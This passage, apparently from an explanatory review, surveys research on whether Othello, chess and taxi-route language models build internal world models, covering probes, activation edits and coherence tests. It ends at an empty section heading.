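Both methods made the predictions match the changed board almost completely. The simpler edit is more convincing because a search through the activations in small steps might find some peculiar change that happens to push the output the right way, while adding one fixed direction leaves much less room for that. The simpler edit works only if the direction the probe found is close to one that later layers use.

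Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares mattered for a particular prediction. They changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's top move fell. In the model trained on random games, almost all the squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. In the model trained on human games, many distant squares also mattered, as one would expect from a model that learned from people trying to win.

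Whether a disc flipped on the latest move can also be read and edited in this way. Nanda and colleagues found directions for this, and when they subtracted the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just flipped, the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. A model would need this information to update a board move by move, because flipped discs are most of the difference between one board and the next. However, 8 layers are too few to update the board this way over a whole game.

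### Information that the model never uses

Hazineh and colleagues found that some smaller models encode the board but do not use it. A model with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe classified roughly 91% of squares correctly in one-layer models, about as well as in the first layer of the full-sized model. But when they edited the board in a one-layer model, its predictions did not change to match.

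The likely reason is that the model computes the board too late to use it. After its only layer, the model turns the vector into move probabilities with a single matrix, which can't check whether a line of discs ends in the right colour. The model must reach its 95% some other way. Anyone who had relied on legal play and an accurate probe, without editing the board, would have wrongly concluded that the model uses it to choose moves.

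Hazineh and colleagues edited the 8-layer model one layer at a time, and their edits changed the predictions mainly in the middle layers. In the last two layers the edits again had no effect, although the probes were most accurate there. The model has apparently finished using the board by then, and the probes are reading leftover information. A model with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one, so using the board doesn't require a large model.

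How much a model depends on its board can also change during a game. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the board was correct on all 64 squares with the earliest layer at which all the predicted moves were legal. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the board was correct, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the model can predict mostly legal moves by finding the empty squares. This is easy because a single round of attention is enough to collect the squares already played. After that round, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

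Edits still worked in the second half of the game, where they reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model therefore seems to have at least two ways of finding legal moves late in the game, one of which uses its representation of the board. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that nobody could describe this shift without assuming that the model represents a board. That is a good argument that the concept is useful, but the edits are much better evidence that it applies to this model.

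### The jet-stream comparison

One can accept all these measurements and still deny that the model represents a board. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss this objection using the example of a climate model. The program simulates the atmosphere and has no variable for the jet stream, but someone with the right background knowledge could train a classifier to find a jet stream in its numbers. Few people would conclude that the program understands jet streams. On this view, the Othello board might likewise be a pattern in the activations that an outside observer can pick out.

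Beckmann and Queloz give three replies: the board is linearly readable, the directions for the squares are arranged somewhat like the board itself, and edits to the board change the model's moves. Linear readability is a weaker reply than it looks, because a jet stream may also be fairly easy to read from simulated winds. The edits don't settle the matter by themselves either, because altering the winds to move the jet stream north would also change the simulated weather.

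The edits differ in how specific they are. To move a jet stream, the programmer has to change wind speeds at a great many points, and the program calculates with those wind speeds. The low error counts show that adding one direction for one square in Othello-GPT changes the moves that depend on that square and leaves the others almost untouched. We would expect this if the later layers calculate with the contents of individual squares. Whether this counts as "understanding" depends more on what the word means than on any measurement.

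The argument based on how the squares are arranged has become stronger since Beckmann and Queloz wrote. Li and colleagues plotted their probes' directions in three dimensions and found that neighbouring squares tended to lie near each other, but the untrained network also showed a more jumbled version of this pattern. Beckmann and Queloz repeated the analysis with "mine" and "yours" probes and found a clearer grid. They noted that they had not tested whether the model uses this grid.

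Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the 192 directions are a list of unrelated items or have parts in common. Their probe learns one vector for each square and one for each of the three possible contents. It turns the model's activations into a table of numbers B and calculates a score for each combination:

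score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

Here r_s is the vector for square s and f_c is the vector for contents c, such as "mine". Only B changes from position to position. The probe must use the same vector for "mine" on D4 as on every other square, and the same vector for D4 whether it is empty, "mine" or "yours". A linear probe has no such constraint on its 192 directions.

Despite this restriction, the new probe reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each type of contents. It used 56,582 weights, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probe to about the same size by a standard method that assumes nothing about squares or colours, its accuracy fell to 85%. The 192 directions therefore share parts that correspond to squares and contents. One of the two numbers for contents mostly separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the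 other separates "mine" from "yours".

The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. Around 60% of the squares with vectors closest to a given square's vector were its neighbours on the board. To test whether the probe itself or the statistics of Othello positions could produce this pattern, Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on artificial activations. They made these by assigning a random vector to every combination of square and contents, then adding the 64 vectors for each position. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors for Othello-GPT, compared with 24% for the artificial activations. So the geometry comes partly from the model and partly from the method and the data.

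Edits made through the new probe worked as well as edits along the linear directions, with almost no errors even when Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once. They claim only that the model's directions can be broken down into products of square and colour vectors, not that the model stores the board that way. Even so, the result makes the board look less like a pattern that exists only for an observer. The training data contains no mention of rows, columns or neighbours, and an observer who only needed to read 192 facts from the model would have no reason to expect them to be organised around the board's geometry.

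### A board made of local rules

Probes and edits don't show whether the model computes the board as a programmer would, with a short procedure that places the disc, follows each of the eight directions from it and flips the discs it traps. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a LessWrong post from 2024, reports evidence that the model has instead learned many separate rules, each of which covers a small part of the board.

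One example from the first two layers amounts to this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, then count B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is often right because A4 is on the top edge, so a disc there often traps the discs directly below it. It is wrong when the discs on B4 or C4 did not flip, because the rule doesn't depend on their colours. In those cases the model needs more layers to get the squares right, as other rules outweigh the mistaken one. The probes show similar revisions across whole boards, with the probability that a square is "yours" rising and falling from layer to layer.

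The later layers also contain specialised neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks. A move can be made legal by any of 1,036 patterns of discs, each consisting of an empty square, a line of opposing discs and one's own disc at the end. The post's researchers looked for neurons that were active only when one of a few such patterns was on the board. Neurons in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers that each matched patterns for a single move detected about 75% of all the patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps because corner squares are never legal in the first few moves. The researchers' best guess was that the whole model is a collection of such rules, but they could not rule out a more compact algorithm working alongside the rules.

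Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how active the neuron would be. In the sixth layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when they replaced such neurons with the trees' output, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

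They also removed only the neurons whose trees matched one particular pattern, such as a certain diagonal that makes a move legal. Excluding squares near the centre, this cut the move's probability to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where the pattern was present. The figure was 0.76% in comparison cases, where a different pattern made the same move legal. This tenfold difference is good evidence that the neurons do what their trees describe. But the move kept at least 1% of its probability in more than nine out of ten cases, so the model must have other ways to recognise legal moves. Singh and colleagues mention circuits that Maar identified in 2025 as one candidate for the rest of the computation. These circuits pass changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not follow local rules.

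One can reasonably ask whether a board produced by local rules is still a board. Several readers of the post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* thought its contrast with a proper algorithm was misleading. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs many local checks, one after another. If the checks all ran at the same time, as they do within a transformer layer, the order that makes the program look systematic would disappear. This reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. The one-sentence definition above does generate all 1,036 patterns that make moves legal. Nobody has found such a description for the rules that work out who owns each disc, and a rule that leaves out the colours of B4 and C4 is not a special case of the real one.

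Another commenter argued that the architecture forces the model to work with provisional estimates of the board and correct them, because the depth limit prevents it from starting with its finished board for the previous move.

The local rules describe how the model works out what is in each square, while the edits show how later layers use the result. Those layers respond to a changed square in the same way whether a rule, a compact algorithm or an experimenter put the value there, even on boards that no game can reach, so in that sense the model has a board. The local rules still affect how reliable that board is. An exact procedure would work for every game, but a collection of approximate rules may fail in positions where several of them go wrong together, and random training games may contain too few of those positions for the model to learn a correction. The post suggests that the 0.01%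 of illegal moves may come from such positions, although its researchers had not checked. The board could therefore be accurate on average and still have serious errors in unusual games, which other researchers have since tested for directly.

### Other models and other rules

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one small architecture, and much of it from the same set of trained weights. But Othello-GPT is not the only model that can learn to play legally from a list of squares. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Pretraining on ordinary language usually made no difference or made the results worse, especially when there were few training games.

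Yuan and Søgaard also claim to have stronger evidence than earlier studies that the models learn the board, and Beckmann and Queloz cite their work for the conclusion that different models arrive at very similar boards. The evidence for this is weaker than for legal play. Yuan and Søgaard gave pairs of models the same partial games, fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to the other's, and measured how similar the results were. The scores ranged from 69% to 97%. But the six models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games and, on random games, still predicted illegal moves between 27% and 38% of the time, so they can't have shared an accurate board. Two models that read the same moves may also have similar activations because both encode the latest move or the length of the game. Yuan and Søgaard did not edit a board in any of their seven models, so it is still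 unknown whether those models use one.

*MetaOthello* (2026) tested board edits in models trained on more than one version of Othello's rules at once. The researchers trained a separate probe on each version, then used the probe from one version to edit the board in another. These edits changed the predicted moves nearly as well as edits with the matching probe, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. A model that has to follow two sets of rules apparently builds related boards for them, and the contents of a square can have much the same effect under both.

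## The same tests in chess

A model has more to track in chess than in Othello. Each square has 13 possible states instead of three, since it can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Pieces also move. If a bishop goes f1c4, c4b3 and b3d5, the last move could equally be a queen's, so a reader of UCI notation has to trace the moves back to f1 to identify the piece. Legality also depends on more conditions. A bishop needs an empty path, no move may leave the mover's own king in check, and castling is legal only if neither the king nor the rook has moved. Chess is easier in one respect, because most moves change just two squares, while an Othello move can flip discs in several directions at once.

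### Asking a model where the pieces are

Toshniwal and colleagues tested a chess model's knowledge of the board without training a probe. They used the GPT-2 small design, with 85 million parameters, and trained the model from scratch on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 games from a database of high-quality play. They cut off 1,000 other games after 51 to 100 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and added one token, either a source square, to see which target square the model predicted, or a piece letter, to see which square it predicted for a piece of that type. They left out pawns, whose moves are too limited to be informative.

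Each test has two versions. In the first, the added token names the piece that moved next in the real game. In the second, it names a different piece that could also have legally moved. The second version is harder because the model learned from good players' games, and some of these pieces had no sensible move.

| Correct predictions | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
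| Legal target, piece that moved next | 74.0% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Legal target, another piece | 65.5% | 85.8% | 91.9% |
| Legal target, piece that moved next, after training with some piece labels | 88.4% | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Legal target, another piece, after training with some piece labels | 80.4% | 87.9% | 93.1% |
| Location of a movable piece of the type that moved next | 91.3% | 98.2% | 100% |
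| Location of a movable piece of another type | 89.3% | 98.6% | 99.6% |

The last two rows also come from models trained with piece labels, since the other models had no way to learn what a piece letter means. The labels appeared in 15% to 25% of the training moves. They helped a great deal with 15,000 training games but hardly at all with 200,000, evidently because the larger set was enough for the model to learn to identify the pieces from the moves alone.

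A model can rank a legal move first without having found every legal move, so Toshniwal and colleagues also checked its lower-ranked predictions. When a piece had five legal targets, for example, they checked the model's top five predictions. On average, 85.6% of these predictions were legal for the model trained on 200,000 games without labels. Some of the shortfall probably reflects chess strategy, because training on real games does little to make a model rank a terrible legal move above an illegal one.

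Some kinds of illegal prediction fell faster than others as the number of training games grew. With 15,000 games and no labels, 168 of the model's 1,000 predictions moved a piece in a way it can never move, such as moving a bishop like a rook. That number fell to 16 with 50,000 games and to 1 with 200,000. Predictions in which another piece blocked the path fell more slowly, from 48 to 30 to 10, as did those that left the mover's king in check, from 40 to 25 to 12. A model only has to follow one chain of moves back to identify the moving piece, but to check a path or the safety of a king, it has to work out the contents of many squares and combine them.

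The piece labels fit the same explanation. With 15,000 games, they cut errors about how a piece moves from 168 to 20, but errors involving blocked paths rose from 48 to 58 and errors involving check barely changed. Some of the rise may be an artefact, since a prediction that gets the piece right can still fail because of a blocked path. Even with 200,000 games, when the model's king was in check and the prompt named another piece that could legally respond, the model chose an illegal square in 16 of 33 cases in the harder version of the test.

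A larger network didn't remove these errors. When both were trained on 200,000 games, a wider model with 24 layers scored 98.2% on pieces that moved next and 94.6% on other pieces, compared with 97.7% and 91.9% for the 12-layer model. When both were trained on 15,000 games, the larger model did worse.

### Why the old moves matter

Toshniwal and colleagues' models did best with access to the whole game, although the legal moves depend only on the current position. The researchers compared full attention with a window of the latest 50 tokens, an LSTM, and two approximations of attention that need less computation, the Reformer and the Performer. The Reformer mostly compares tokens that a hashing method has sorted into the same group, while the Performer estimates the attention weights instead of computing them exactly.

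| Legal target for the piece that moved next | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 74.0% | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Latest 50 tokens | 69.5% | 86.0% | 95.8% (doubtful) |
| Reformer | 71.0% | 86.4% | 88.0% |
| Performer | 65.4% | 89.2% | 95.8% |
| LSTM | 60.2% | 73.8% | 93.4% |

The windowed model's result for 200,000 games may be a copying error. The paper prints the same five scores for that model and the Performer, and the Performer's separately listed errors add up to these scores. The scores probably belong to the Performer, which leaves the effect of the window at this training-set size unknown. The two smaller training sets don't have this problem, and their results show drops of 4.5 and 6.9 percentage points. The Reformer's weak result with 200,000 games also needs caution, because its training became unstable and stopped early.

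A transformer may need the old moves because it has to work out the position again at every token, and a piece that last moved 140 tokens ago doesn't appear in the latest 50. A rook that has never moved is even harder to locate, because the evidence that it is on a1 is that no move in the whole game has touched a1.

This is still possible with the window, because each layer can pass information across another 49 tokens. In principle, 12 layers could carry it nearly 600 tokens, which is longer than any of the test games. But a fact from 140 tokens back needs at least three layers to arrive, which leaves fewer layers for checking paths and kings. The tokens in between must also carry the fact forward before there is any sign that it will matter. With full attention, the model can look up the old move directly when it becomes relevant.

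The LSTM's results suggest that much of the benefit of full attention comes from making the task easier to learn. The LSTM can't look back at earlier moves, and with 50,000 training games it was 19 points behind full attention. With 200,000 games the gap shrank to about four points, although the LSTM had fewer than half as many parameters. By then it had apparently learned to keep most of the information it needed.

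Earlier moves also contain information that the current position does not. A game full of blunders suggests that the next move will be weak too, and a model trained to predict moves can use this pattern even though it doesn't affect which moves are legal.

### Reading the board square by square

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, repeated the Othello experiments on chess models trained on human games. Probes had worked less well on the Othello model trained on human games. Karvonen suspected that there were too few human Othello games, and used 16 million chess games from the chess website Lichess.

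Karvonen trained two models, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. Both read games one character at a time in standard algebraic notation. A move such as Nf3 names the piece and its destination but usually not its starting square, so the models had to work out which knight could reach f3. The smaller model made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. The larger model scored 64%, counting a draw as half a win, against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess program. That setting plays at about 1300 Elo, the level of a casual player. All 100 games sampled from the larger model had diverged from every training game by the tenth turn.

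The linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of the 12 piece types. On games that were not used to train the models or the probes, the best probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly for the smaller model and 99.6% for the larger one. For untrained networks of the same sizes, the figures were 75.0% and 74.7%.

Those control figures are high because many squares are empty and many pieces stay near where they started. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, measured how much this can inflate a probe's accuracy. They trained 24 chess models, mainly to look for move sequences that provoke illegal moves, and scored their probes both on all squares and only on squares that held a piece or where the probe predicted one. For a model trained on 500,000 random games, accuracy was 84% on all squares but 60% on the smaller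 set. For a model trained on 16 million Lichess games, it was 97% and 92%. As the board empties during a game, a probe can get steadily worse at finding pieces while its accuracy on all squares barely changes.

Karvonen's results don't depend on empty squares in this way. A separate score for each type of piece, which penalises both missed pieces and false detections, was at least 0.97 out of 1 for both trained models and between 0.47 and 0.69 for the untrained networks. As in Othello, the results don't measure how often the whole board is right. If errors were independent, the smaller model's 99.1% accuracy per square would mean a perfect board only 56% of the time. The probes also cover only the pieces, so they don't test castling rights or en passant.

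Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in labelling pieces as "mine" or "yours", but trained separate probes for White's moves and Black's moves. Within either set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the experiment can't show which kind of label fits the model better. Balogh and Jelasity used fixed labels for white and black pieces and got up to 97% of squares right with linear probes, whereas fixed labels had failed badly in Othello. A plausible reason is that a chess piece never changes colour, and the two sides start at opposite ends of the board with pawns that move in opposite directions, so encoding whether a piece is White's or Black's is more useful in chess.

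Probes read the board most accurately at layer 6 of Karvonen's 8-layer model, but they did not reach comparable accuracy until layer 12 of the 16-layer model. The larger model spread the work over twice as many layers and ended up with a slightly more accurate board. If it had worked out the board as quickly as it could before choosing a move, it should have represented the board accurately by about layer 6. A model may therefore use more layers to compute something than it needs.

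### Does the same position look the same?

Different move orders can lead to the same board. For example, e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 and g1f3 b8c6 e2e4 e7e5 produce the same arrangement of pieces. If a model works out the position and discards the move order, its activations after both sequences should be similar.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested this with a 12-layer model they trained on 94 million Lichess games. They collected move sequences that ended in the same arrangement of pieces and measured the cosine similarity of the activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Before the first layer, the similarity was 0.04 higher for activations from the same arrangement than for activations from arbitrary positions. The difference was 0.44 after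 layer 5 and 0.70 after layer 12.

Davis and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model represents the position regardless of the moves that led to it. The rise through the middle layers supports this, but the final figure is weaker evidence because the last layers prepare the next move, and the same position usually calls for the same moves. Sequences that reach the same position also tend to share most of their moves, while arbitrary positions come from quite different games. A stricter comparison would use sequences that share most of their moves but end in different positions. The activations were not identical even at the last layer, so they could still hold other information about the game.

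The models also keep information about how well the players are playing. Karvonen trained a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 Elo from those rated above 2050, although the games the models read include no ratings. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for the larger model and 69.3% for an untrained network of the same size. It was most accurate at the last layer, after the board had become readable.

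Karvonen also used this estimate to change how well the models played. He subtracted the average activations in 2,000 low-rated games from the average in 2,000 high-rated games to get a "skill vector", which he added to the activations during play. In ordinary games, adding the vector raised the larger model's score against Stockfish only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting it lowered the score to 11.9%. These matches used a different limit on Stockfish's calculations from the earlier ones.

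The skill vector had a much greater effect in games that began with 20 random moves, where it raised the larger model's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe had classified 99.4% of such games as low-rated, so a good part of the drop from the model's 69.6% score in normal games seems to have come from imitating the kind of player who would make random moves. Errors in the model's board could account for some of the remaining difference. Weak play in unfamiliar positions is therefore poor evidence about whether a model is tracking the board or has only memorised normal play.

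### Removing a piece from the board

To test whether a model uses its internal board, Karvonen chose a piece the model was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the model's activations. As in the Othello tests, a model that uses its internal board should then choose moves that are legal without that pawn.

| Legal moves | On the real board | On the board without the piece |
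|---|---|---|
| 16-layer model, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16-layer model, after the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8-layer model, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8-layer model, after the edit | 81.8% | 90.4% |

After the edit, the larger model moved other pieces as if the edited square were empty. On the real board, 14.6% of its moves were illegal, compared with only 8.0% on the changed board, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only if the piece was gone. For example, a queen might move to c2, which the pawn still occupies on the real board. Merely discouraging moves from c2 would not explain this, because the model's other moves should then still be legal with the pawn in place.

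The edits were less clean than those in Othello. When Karvonen removed the c2 pawn, the probes' readings for the other pawns also became less distinct. Choosing the strength of the edit separately for each position raised the share of legal moves to about 98%, but that figure is an upper limit because it came from trying different strengths until one worked.

Davis and colleagues repeated the removal test on nearly 500,000 cases. They measured how much probability the model gave to tokens that could form part of a legal move on the board without the piece. This rose from about 41% before the edit to 89% after it. As a control, they used a random vector of the same length, which left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the effect depended on the edit's direction and not just its size.

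They also edited several squares at once. After e2e4 d7d5, their model gave 75.8% of its probability to White's pawn on e4 capturing the pawn on d5. They changed the activations so that Black's pawns stood on d7 and e5, as they would after e2e4 e7e5. In that position, White's e4 pawn is blocked and has no legal move. After the edit, the model gave almost no probability to moving that pawn and 76% to moving the pawn from d2. The edit changed only Black's pieces, on four squares, so it must have changed White's options through its effect on the e4 pawn. This is only one example, but it tests the use of the board more directly than deleting the piece that was about to move.

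As in Othello, the best layers for reading and changing the board sometimes differed. Davis and colleagues' probes were most accurate around layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. In Karvonen's 8-layer model, single-layer edits worked best at the fifth layer, where 85.5% of the resulting moves were legal. At the last layer, 42.5% were legal, about the same as with no edit.

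This helps reconcile these results with Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion that the board their probes read has no causal role in most of their models. They trained some models both to predict moves and to make the board readable by a linear probe at the last layer. For the model trained on 16 million Lichess games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0% to almost 100%, but the share of legal moves in ordinary games stayed at about 99.8%. The changes to the last layer's activations that would improve the probe's reading were also almost unrelated to those that would improve the move prediction.

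However, their probes read only the last layer, where Karvonen's edits no longer worked. A model can use a board in its middle layers and no longer need it at the end. Their results are good evidence that a readable board at the last layer contributes little to move prediction, but they don't show that the models ignore the board in earlier layers.

### General-purpose models

All of these models learned only from chess. A general-purpose model's training data includes chess games among a vast amount of other text, and very few researchers have looked for a board inside such a model. Modenbach's *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling* (May 2026) did so as a step in a study of how models choose between two likely words. The study used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (September 2024) and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct (March 2025), two models with public weights, without any further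 training. Both are old enough to be far behind the best models of late 2026.

Modenbach trained 737 linear probes, each of which classified positions by a yes-or-no question, such as whether the player to move had a knight on f3. The probes used layer 20 of Qwen and layer 30 of Mistral, where they were most accurate. In most positions almost every answer is no, so Modenbach selected positions from random legal games to balance the yes and no answers. Chance accuracy is therefore about 50%, and guessing that a square is empty improves on it very little.

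| Accuracy of the 737 probes | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest probe | 82.5% | 76.0% |
| Median probe | 96.6% | 88.7% |
| Strongest probe | 100% | 98.9% |

Qwen's activations evidently contain a lot of information about where pieces are, and Mistral's contain noticeably less. Modenbach concludes that such models learn a representation of chess without special training. The probes support a weaker claim, because the games were in standard algebraic notation, which names both the piece and its target square. If "Nf3" appears in the text, a knight is probably on f3. A probe could do quite well by detecting that the move occurred, even if the model had not tracked whether the knight later left or was captured. Qwen's weakest probe was for a bishop on f1, where a white bishop starts the game and which the text may never mention. Modenbach reports no untrained control or comparison with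 a simple lookup that would show how much this matters.

An example in the same paper shows the difference between recalling moves and tracking the position. In a random game, after each side had made 18 moves, the model listed where the pieces were before recommending a move. It listed white knights on b7 and d6, but these were the current and previous squares of a single knight, and the other knight, on h3, was missing. It also put one white bishop on both b2 and e5, and placed Black's light-squared bishop on e4 and f5 when it had already moved to g6. The list omitted White's queen and the bishop on f1, neither of which had moved. Almost every square it named appeared somewhere in the moves.

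This is a single answer, and a model may represent the position more accurately in its activations than in its written output. Testing this would require editing the board state inside a general-purpose model and checking whether its moves change to match. Modenbach did not attempt this, and no one seems to have published such a test on newer models. Only the companies that own the strongest models could run it on them, because it requires access to the activations.

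## When a model encodes the position and still makes illegal moves

Illegal moves are the usual evidence against an internal board. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model with a correct account of the position would not make an illegal move.
2. Models make illegal moves.
3. Therefore they have no correct account of the position.

Even the best chess models described so far sometimes make illegal moves, but it is doubtful that a model that encodes the position would always play legally. To play legally, a model has to work out the position, make it available to the layers that choose the move, apply the rules to it, and rank a legal move above every illegal one. An illegal move shows that one of these steps went wrong, but not which. People sometimes make illegal moves with the board in front of them, which is why the laws of chess set penalties for it.

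A more careful version of the argument relies on the pattern of errors. If a model has a correct board and occasionally makes mistakes, its errors should look like noise around that board, whereas no single board should fit the output of a model that has only a collection of habits. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for economists who use these models, warns that we cannot assume the errors are noise around an accurate world model. The warning is fair, and much of the evidence for it comes from one research group's tests on board games and a street map.

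### Two tests of coherence

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, started from a weakness in the most common test, which is to count how often the next move is legal. They imagined a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without seeing the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because hardly any columns are full.

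A better test checks moves further ahead. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, implies that two game states differ only if some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other. That sequence can be long. Suppose a chess game starts e2e4 e7e5, and both kings then step forward and back with e1e2 e8e7 e2e1 e7e8. The pieces are back where they were after the first two moves, and White has the same legal moves, but both sides have lost the right to castle. The shortest continuation that reveals the difference has five moves, counting both sides, for example g1f3 b8c6 f1c4 g8f6 e1g1, where the last move is castling.

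Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea. Both need only a model's output probabilities.

- Same position, same continuations. The experimenter finds two move histories that lead to the same position and samples 30 continuations from the model after the first. The model passes if, after the second history, it also gives every step of every continuation a probability above 1%.
- Different positions, different continuations. The experimenter finds two histories that lead to different positions and lists short continuations that are legal after only one of them. The score is the share of these that the model accepts after the right history and rejects after the other.

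They applied both tests to the two Othello models that Li and colleagues had trained. They also replaced some of the models' moves with random legal ones, which they called detours, and let the models play on.

| Othello model | Same position | Different positions | Fully legal games, 1% detours | Fully legal games, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on championship games | 0% | 27% | 66% | 5% |
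| Trained on random games | 98% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

Nanda and colleagues had the most success reading and editing the board of the model trained on random games, so the output tests and the interventions agree for that model. The championship model's score of zero is harder to interpret. It learned to imitate strong players, so it can give a legal but poor move less than 1% probability, which the test counts as ruling the move out. A small difference in the probability it gives one move after two histories is enough to fail. The detour test is better evidence because it counts illegal moves directly. The championship model breaks down when one move in ten is unexpected, so it has learned something much narrower than the rules of Othello.

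### The taxi model and its impossible map

For the study's best-known result, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions such as N or SW. The models had to predict the next direction, and their training data contained no map. The current intersection corresponds to the board position, and a turn is legal if a street leaves that intersection in that direction. The real network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

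One model was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes disturbed by simulated traffic, and one on random walks. All three predicted legal next turns at least about 99% of the time, and the shortest-route model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. Most scores on the coherence tests were much lower. On the same-position test, the shortest-route model scored 10%, the traffic model 5% and the random-walk model 50%. On the different-positions test, the shortest-route model scored 20%, the traffic model 24% and the random-walk model 100%.

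The researchers then tried to rebuild the map implied by the random-walk model's rides. They traced 6,400 generated rides through Manhattan, using real streets wherever possible and inventing a street only when the model made a turn that no real street allowed. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they corrupted correct rides at the model's error rate. The map rebuilt from those rides was much closer to Manhattan, so random slips on top of a good map did not seem to explain the model's errors. MIT's article for the public, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, states this conclusion in its headline.

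### Looking for the map inside the model

A model's output depends on both its internal map and how the model uses that map, and the output alone doesn't separate the two. So in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. For each of 4,516 intersections, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave them one direction per intersection.

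On rides left out of the averages, these directions identified the taxi's current intersection 99.7% of the time at layer 18. They were also accurate at less busy intersections, correctly identifying 99.6% of the intersections in those rides on at least 90% of visits.

To find out whether the model uses this information, they ran what they call a teleportation test. They chose two intersections that were each one turn from the same destination but needed different turns to reach it. With the taxi at the first, they subtracted the first intersection's direction from the activations at layer 11 and added the second's. The model then chose the correct turn for the second intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the edit, and edits with randomly chosen intersections produced it in 8% of cases. In a larger run, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the 4,202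 intersections they could test.

A map has to record how streets connect places, as well as the places themselves. Beckmann and colleagues ran two tests of whether the model represents these connections. First, they added the direction for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most at the next token. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Second, they trained linear probes to predict where each possible turn would lead, including turns the taxi did not take. At intersections left out of the probes' training, 89.2% of predictions were right, compared with 0.03% when the researchers shuffled the answers.

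Their result on how the model keeps its place is the most directly relevant to whether a transformer carries a position forward. On rides of 27 to 34 turns, they removed either the position information or the turn information from the cached keys and values of earlier tokens, then ran the model on the latest token.

| What the latest token could read from earlier tokens | Current intersection identified |
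|---|---|
| Everything | 99.8% |
| Everything except the directions for past turns | 99.0% |
| Position information from the last 20 turns only | 99.2% |
| Position information from the last 6 turns only | 91.7% |
| Position information from the last turn only | 60.0% |
| No past position information | 14.8% |

The model therefore works out its position mainly from its recent positions rather than by adding up all the turns since the start. Without past positions, it still identified the intersection 69.2% of the time on rides of only 2 to 4 turns, so it can also work from the turns when there are few of them. The model stores derived facts in earlier key-value cache entries and uses them, rather than overwriting a single record, and one stored position is not enough for reliable tracking.

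Beckmann and colleagues changed only what the latest token could read and left the earlier tokens' computations alone, so their experiment shows that the model uses stored positions but not how it computes them. The model cannot compute them in a chain with one layer per turn, because a ride can last 99 turns and the position is already readable at layer 18.

The model also has a separate representation of the direction to the destination, which the researchers call a goal compass. When they removed it, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of distant destinations reached fell from 94% to 23%. A model can therefore make legal turns and still fail to reach its destination, and someone who counted only completed rides would wrongly blame its knowledge of the map.

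### How a good map produces illegal turns

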